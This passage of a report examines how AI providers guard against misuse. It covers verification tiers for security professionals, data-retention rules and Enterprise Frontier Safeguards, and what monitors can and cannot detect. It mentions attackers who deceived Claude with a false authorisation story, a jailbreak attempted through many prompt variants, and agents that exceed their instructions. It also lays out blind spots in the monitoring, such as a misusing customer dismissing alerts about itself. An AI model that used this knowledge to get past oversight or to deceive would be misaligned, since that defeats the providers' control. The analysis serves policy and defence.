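Anthropic says weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, which would presumably make that bypass a CJS-0. Yet the government's response led to 19 days without Fable 5. An agreed scale might have prevented such a strong reaction, but only if the government trusted the score. A provider that grades its own failures has a reason to be lenient, so an outside body would have to check at least the comparison with weaker models.

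### Why the text cannot show permission

A request to find a way past a particular website's login page and prove that it works could come from a thief or from a penetration tester hired by the site's owner to look for weaknesses. Anthropic classifies such work as high-risk dual use and says that the legitimate case depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

Neither fact is in the text. The tester could add that she has a signed contract, but the thief can write the same sentence. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude a similar story, and it believed them. The problem can be written as a formula:

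odds of permission after reading = odds before reading × P(text | permission) ÷ P(text | no permission).

Suppose nine out of ten requests of a given kind come from authorised testers and the rest come from attackers. If both groups are equally likely to write a particular text, reading it leaves the odds at nine to one, and a better text classifier cannot improve them. Blocking all of these requests stops nine testers for each attacker, and allowing them all helps one attacker for every nine testers.

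Evidence from outside the conversation can change the odds that a sender is an authorised tester rather than an attacker. Suppose 1,000 senders include 900 authorised testers and 100 attackers, and a check of identity and credentials accepts 80% of the testers and 5% of the attackers. It would accept 720 testers and five attackers, raising the odds from 9:1 to 144:1. But it would also reject 180 authorised testers.

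OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that customers confirm they have the right access by asking the model to demonstrate a publicly known flaw from 2025 in software for building websites. It gives two sample responses to the same request. In one, the model builds a demonstration that runs only on the user's own computer, and in the other, it refuses and offers to build a tool that checks for the flaw instead. OpenAI tells customers who get a refusal to check their approval and settings first.

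### Verified access for professionals

Anthropic and OpenAI both block fewer requests from security professionals who pass a verification check. Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded from one level to three in October 2026. OpenAI's program, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, confirming reported flaws |
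| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying individually | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models, but not on GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to special cybersecurity models |

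According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individual applicants must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations must also give their registration details. A company's own red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, must show that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. This requirement comes closest to supplying the fact missing from the login-page example, although Anthropic still relies on the company's word that each test was approved. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the highest tier.

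Both companies also want to keep attackers from taking over a verified account. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, and Anthropic's higher tiers require sign-in methods that resist phishing.

Monitoring continues after verification. Anthropic requires data retention by default to look for misuse, and human reviewers may examine automated flags. It prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction, among other things, in every tier. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it, and the models may still refuse some risky requests afterwards. OpenAI does not expect the identity checks to prevent all misuse, according to its *Request Daybreak Access*.

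### Who is left out?

An independent penetration tester can get Anthropic's Defense tier or Daybreak Blue, but neither company accepts individual applications for its offensive-testing tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work, so a new firm cannot qualify this way even if its staff are highly skilled.

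Even an approved firm cannot immediately use Claude to test its clients' systems. Anthropic limits the basic approval to an organisation's own security work and requires a separate application for each service the organisation sells. OpenAI likewise restricts Daybreak to internal work and sends companies with outside customers to a partner programme.

Anthropic may reject other organisations because of where they operate or whom they serve. It considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days and use the ordinary models in the meantime.

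Biologists have had fewer options. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers more permissive safeguards, but it was invite-only in September 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026). Researchers can now apply. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

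Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares verified access with the rules that require banks to confirm a customer's identity before opening an account. In the United States, those rules come from laws that apply to every bank, but each AI company writes its own criteria. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the companies therefore help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

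This power matters most for defenders with little money or few formal credentials, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. They can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites them to apply for subsidised access but does not guarantee it. Outsiders would need to know how many legitimate applicants each programme turns away to judge how well it reaches these defenders.

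## What data must be kept, and who may read it?

A monitor can compare today's request with last week's only if someone has kept last week's. Some business customers have negotiated zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store their prompts or responses after answering. Blocking classifiers still check each exchange, but afterwards no text remains to compare with later requests.

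Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that finding misuse spread over several sessions and accounts requires storing traffic for a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who tries to jailbreak a model with hundreds of slight variations of one prompt.

### What a storage window can show

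Suppose a harmful task has five parts, and a user obtains them on days 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10. A monitor flags the user once it has access to four of the parts together.

| Text kept for | Most parts visible at once | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | No flag |
| 7 days | 3 | No flag |
| 30 days | 5 | Flag on day 8, when the fourth part appears |

The 30-day window exposes the user two days before the last part. An eight-day window would have done the same, so the example supports keeping text longer than a week, but not for any particular number of days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes a similar point about Anthropic's real rule. The company says it needs data "for a meaningful period of time" but does not argue that this must be 30 days.

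Anthropic's published cases don't settle the number either. The distillation campaigns described earlier lasted from ten to about 45 days, but campaigns that large would probably stand out within a week. A long window helps most against slow misuse with few requests. But it also gives innocent users more time to accumulate activity that looks suspicious, as the calculation for Magnet showed.

A provider can keep records that reveal less than the text does. Under its ZDR agreements, Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy. Those results could show that an account had triggered 40 flags in a month, but they would not expose the user in the table if each part of the task looked harmless and scored low. A checklist like Magnet's could expose that user, but only if experts had described the task in advance. Storing the text also allows a provider to search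 the past month for earlier examples when it learns of a new kind of attack.

### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring all prompts and responses to be stored for 30 days for what it calls Covered Models, whose abilities make misuse riskier. By late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos.

The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, since Anthropic already stored their conversations. It affected organisations with ZDR, which had to permit storage or use other models. An organisation can permit storage in one workspace, a separate area within its account, and keep ZDR in the others. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, points out that using one of these models voided a negotiated ZDR agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out.

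By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Sources disagree about where the text goes when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company. Hacker Neus, a copy of a discussion forum, quotes AWS's June announcement that the data would leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic's current documentation, *API and data retention*, says the text stays with the cloud company on both Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform. AWS's page on abuse detection, described at the start, agrees, so AWS and Anthropic have apparently changed the arrangement since June. However, Google Cloud's terms required customers of Fable 5 to share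 their text with Anthropic. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, which may explain the difference.

### The privacy objection and the security reply

A provider that wants to find the 1,000 harmful conversations in the example of 10 million by looking across days must also store the rest, which come from people who have done nothing wrong. Agents make the stored material more sensitive because they read whatever they work on. A commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* pointed out that "all traffic" from a coding agent amounts to a company's entire codebase.

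The same commenter objected that Anthropic promised to delete data after 30 days only "in almost all cases", which would let it keep data for as long as it liked. Anthropic's documentation partly addresses this by setting a two-year limit for flagged chats and sessions. But flagging is automated, and most flags are false when misuse is rare, so some harmless conversations will be stored for much longer than a month.

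Companies had the more practical complaint that if Anthropic stores their data, they have to notify all their customers, change contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Some also hold material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows companies to have outside firms process personal data under contract, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is too sweeping when it claims that storing proprietary data violates the law.

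Defenders of monitoring reply that it also protects the customers who object to it. Anthropic has seen thieves use credentials stolen from business customers. Each of a thief's requests can look ordinary, and only a comparison with the customer's normal traffic shows that something is wrong. The chikungunya case is evidence that deletion can hide serious misuse. Anthropic missed the covert research platform partly because its traffic passed through a service with zero data retention (ZDR).

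That case shows that someone needs to be able to examine traffic over time, but not that Anthropic has to hold the text or that its employees have to read it. Anthropic eventually gave way on both of those points.

### From rule to compromise

Bloomberg's Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (2026), quotes a company report predicting that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero data retention arrangement in August. Anthropic had already decided not to apply the policy to its latest Opus model.

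On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. It opened a public beta on 23 November. In the meantime, it has let eligible organisations use Fable with ZDR for their internal applications.

This temporary exception weakens the claim that storage is necessary. Anthropic may have judged that a bank it has vetted is unlikely to misuse the model, in which case knowing the customer partly replaces monitoring. It may also have feared losing the bank to OpenAI. Either way, it accepted being unable to compare these customers' unflagged requests over time for some months.

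### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

In the full arrangement, data moves as follows:

1. The customer's software sends a request, and Claude answers it. Anthropic's real-time safeguards work as usual.
2. The service writes an encrypted record to storage that the customer rents from a cloud company, then deletes its temporary copy. The record can include the prompt, the response and Claude's reasoning.
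3. Automated software scans recent records together. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials or agents that exceed their instructions.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". This lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or responses.
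5. The customer's security staff collect the Safety Case, review the transcripts and report back to Anthropic.

The customer controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log. Anthropic does not use the records to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

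Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for the storage. Exchanges in Sharma and colleagues' sample averaged about 20,000 tokens. At that length, a million exchanges a day produce roughly 80 gigabytes of text daily, or 2.4 terabytes over 30 days. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg he expects the fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already spend on cloud storage.

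Press accounts differ on what Anthropic sees. In September, Help Net Security wrote that the alert went to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic would read it. Turow later gave a more specific account, in which Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* likewise reports that the company receives metadata without the underlying text.

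It is also unclear how the customer's staff read a flagged transcript. Abdullahi writes that they review it, but according to documentation cited in Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the records are in a protected format that staff cannot read directly. Both can be true if reviewers use the identification numbers to find the conversation in the company's own logs, or if a separate tool opens the records for them. The protected format would keep Claude's reasoning from an employee who wanted to copy the model, though Anthropic may have chosen it for other reasons.

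Turow spoke of "occasional 15-minute scans", which presumably means that each scan takes 15 minutes, not that one starts every 15 minutes. The interval between scans matters because harm that takes seconds can be over before the next one.

### What "zero" means

TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that EFS keeps activity data in the customer's cloud, and that it comes with a promise that prompts and outputs won't be stored. Both can be true because, according to Anthropic's documentation, "not stored" under EFS ZDR means not stored by Anthropic, and the customer must keep the text for 30 days. Under the older kind of ZDR, now called Legacy ZDR, Anthropic does not store the text after it returns the answer, and the customer doesn't have to store it either.

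The news site The Stack wrote in September that customers could store the data under their own retention policies. Metz's account of the November beta, which requires 30 days of retention, is newer and fits the documentation better. Customers can presumably keep the records longer than that but not delete them earlier.

Neither kind of ZDR covers everything a customer might do with Claude. If a law firm uploads a contract through the Files API, Anthropic keeps a copy until someone deletes it or it expires. Nothing stops the firm from using most uncovered features by mistake, but under EFS, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs because it would have to store them.

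| Data held by Anthropic | How long |
|---|---|
| Covered Models, without ZDR | At least 30 days |
| Flagged chats and sessions, even under ZDR | Up to 2 years |
| Batch jobs | 29 days |
| Data from running code on Anthropic's servers | Up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | Until deletion or expiry |
| Transcripts of local Claude Code sessions, kept for an organisation's compliance records | 6 years by default, but not where ZDR is in effect |

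These periods apply to business customers. No consumer plan offers ZDR, so paying for a more expensive personal subscription does not stop Anthropic from storing data.

Anthropic lists the two-year exception under a heading that applies regardless of the arrangement, although it also promises that its staff will not review EFS content. A company that chooses EFS and has privileged documents should ask whether a flag from a real-time classifier would let Anthropic keep a copy.

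### If the customer ignores the alert

EFS suits a company when one of its employees or agents misuses the model, or when someone has stolen a password. The company wants the misuse to stop, and its security staff can often judge a flag better than a reviewer at Anthropic could, because they know which employee was supposed to be working at the time.

If the company is the abuser, the alert goes to the people it is about. They learn that the monitor has flagged them, and they can dismiss the case. For example, the group that attacked about fifty organisations would be very unlikely to have reported itself. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering EFS only to eligible organisations, but a respectable company can also break the rules, and someone may take over its account.

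Companies that sell products built on Claude are a harder case, because Anthropic knows less about a user when there are more companies in between. Under the temporary arrangement, some of these companies can offer ZDR to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic.

An honest company may lack reviewers. Suppose its agents run a million sessions a month and the scans flag 0.1% of them. If each of the 1,000 cases takes half an hour, the company needs about three full-time reviewers, and most of what they read will probably be harmless. A large bank can afford them, but a small firm might leave the alerts unread, and no Anthropic employee would review the transcripts instead.

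Anthropic can still block requests as they arrive, because its usage policy and real-time classifiers continue to apply. It also has the alerts, so it has reason to question a customer that dismisses fifty serious cases without explanation. Under the temporary arrangement, Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw ZDR in response to misuse, and it could presumably do the same with EFS.

The provider cannot read the transcript to check whether the alert is correct. If it bans the customer anyway, it risks repeating the apparent mistake through which Belo lost more than 60 accounts. If it waits for the customer's explanation, a dishonest customer gains time. An independent reviewer whom both sides trust could read the few disputed transcripts, but the published design does not include one.

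EFS also seems to be limited to one customer's storage. Clio and the monitor tested by Brown and colleagues compare requests across customers. To do the same, software would have to read several companies' records together, and the companies would be unlikely to allow that. Anthropic could still link customers through payment details or network addresses.

No one has published figures on how much misuse the scans catch or how many false alarms they raise, either. Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza EFS* notes that EFS's effectiveness will have to be evaluated once it operates on a larger scale. That will be difficult because Anthropic cannot read a random sample of the traffic to look for missed cases. It will depend on reports from customers, who can report only on the cases the software flagged.

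### When the provider cannot read anything

OpenAI offers zero data retention on its most advanced models to eligible customers. Metz reports that the company is also running an alpha test of private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its model processes them.

Zero data retention limits what a provider keeps, but the text still passes through the provider's systems in readable form. Private inference would remove the provider's access to that text. These systems usually run the model inside protected hardware, where the software can read the text but the server operator cannot. A classifier can run in the same hardware and block an answer. It could also release a verdict, such as "likely malware", without releasing the text.

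The table compares the checks that remain possible. The last column is an inference from how such systems generally work, not a description of OpenAI's trial.

| Check | Provider stores text | Legacy ZDR | EFS | Private inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking classifiers and probes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside the protected hardware |
| Counting an account's earlier flags | Yes | Yes | Yes | If verdicts leave the hardware |
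| Comparing text from different days | Yes | Only flagged text | In the customer's storage | If the hardware can reopen encrypted records |
| Review by the provider's staff | Flagged text | Flagged text that it has kept | No | No |
| Payment, network and timing data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row does not depend on reading anything, so Khilar's timing method would still work, with the limits described earlier.

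Private inference would make a wrong verdict harder to correct. With stored text, a reviewer can discover that the "malware" was a student's exercise, clear the account and pass the example to the people who train the classifier. If only the verdict leaves the hardware, the provider has to rely on either the classifier's verdict or the customer's word. The provider could let the customer release the disputed exchange, and an innocent customer often would. But a law firm might have to refuse because the exchange contains a client's secrets, and its refusal would look the same as a guilty customer's.
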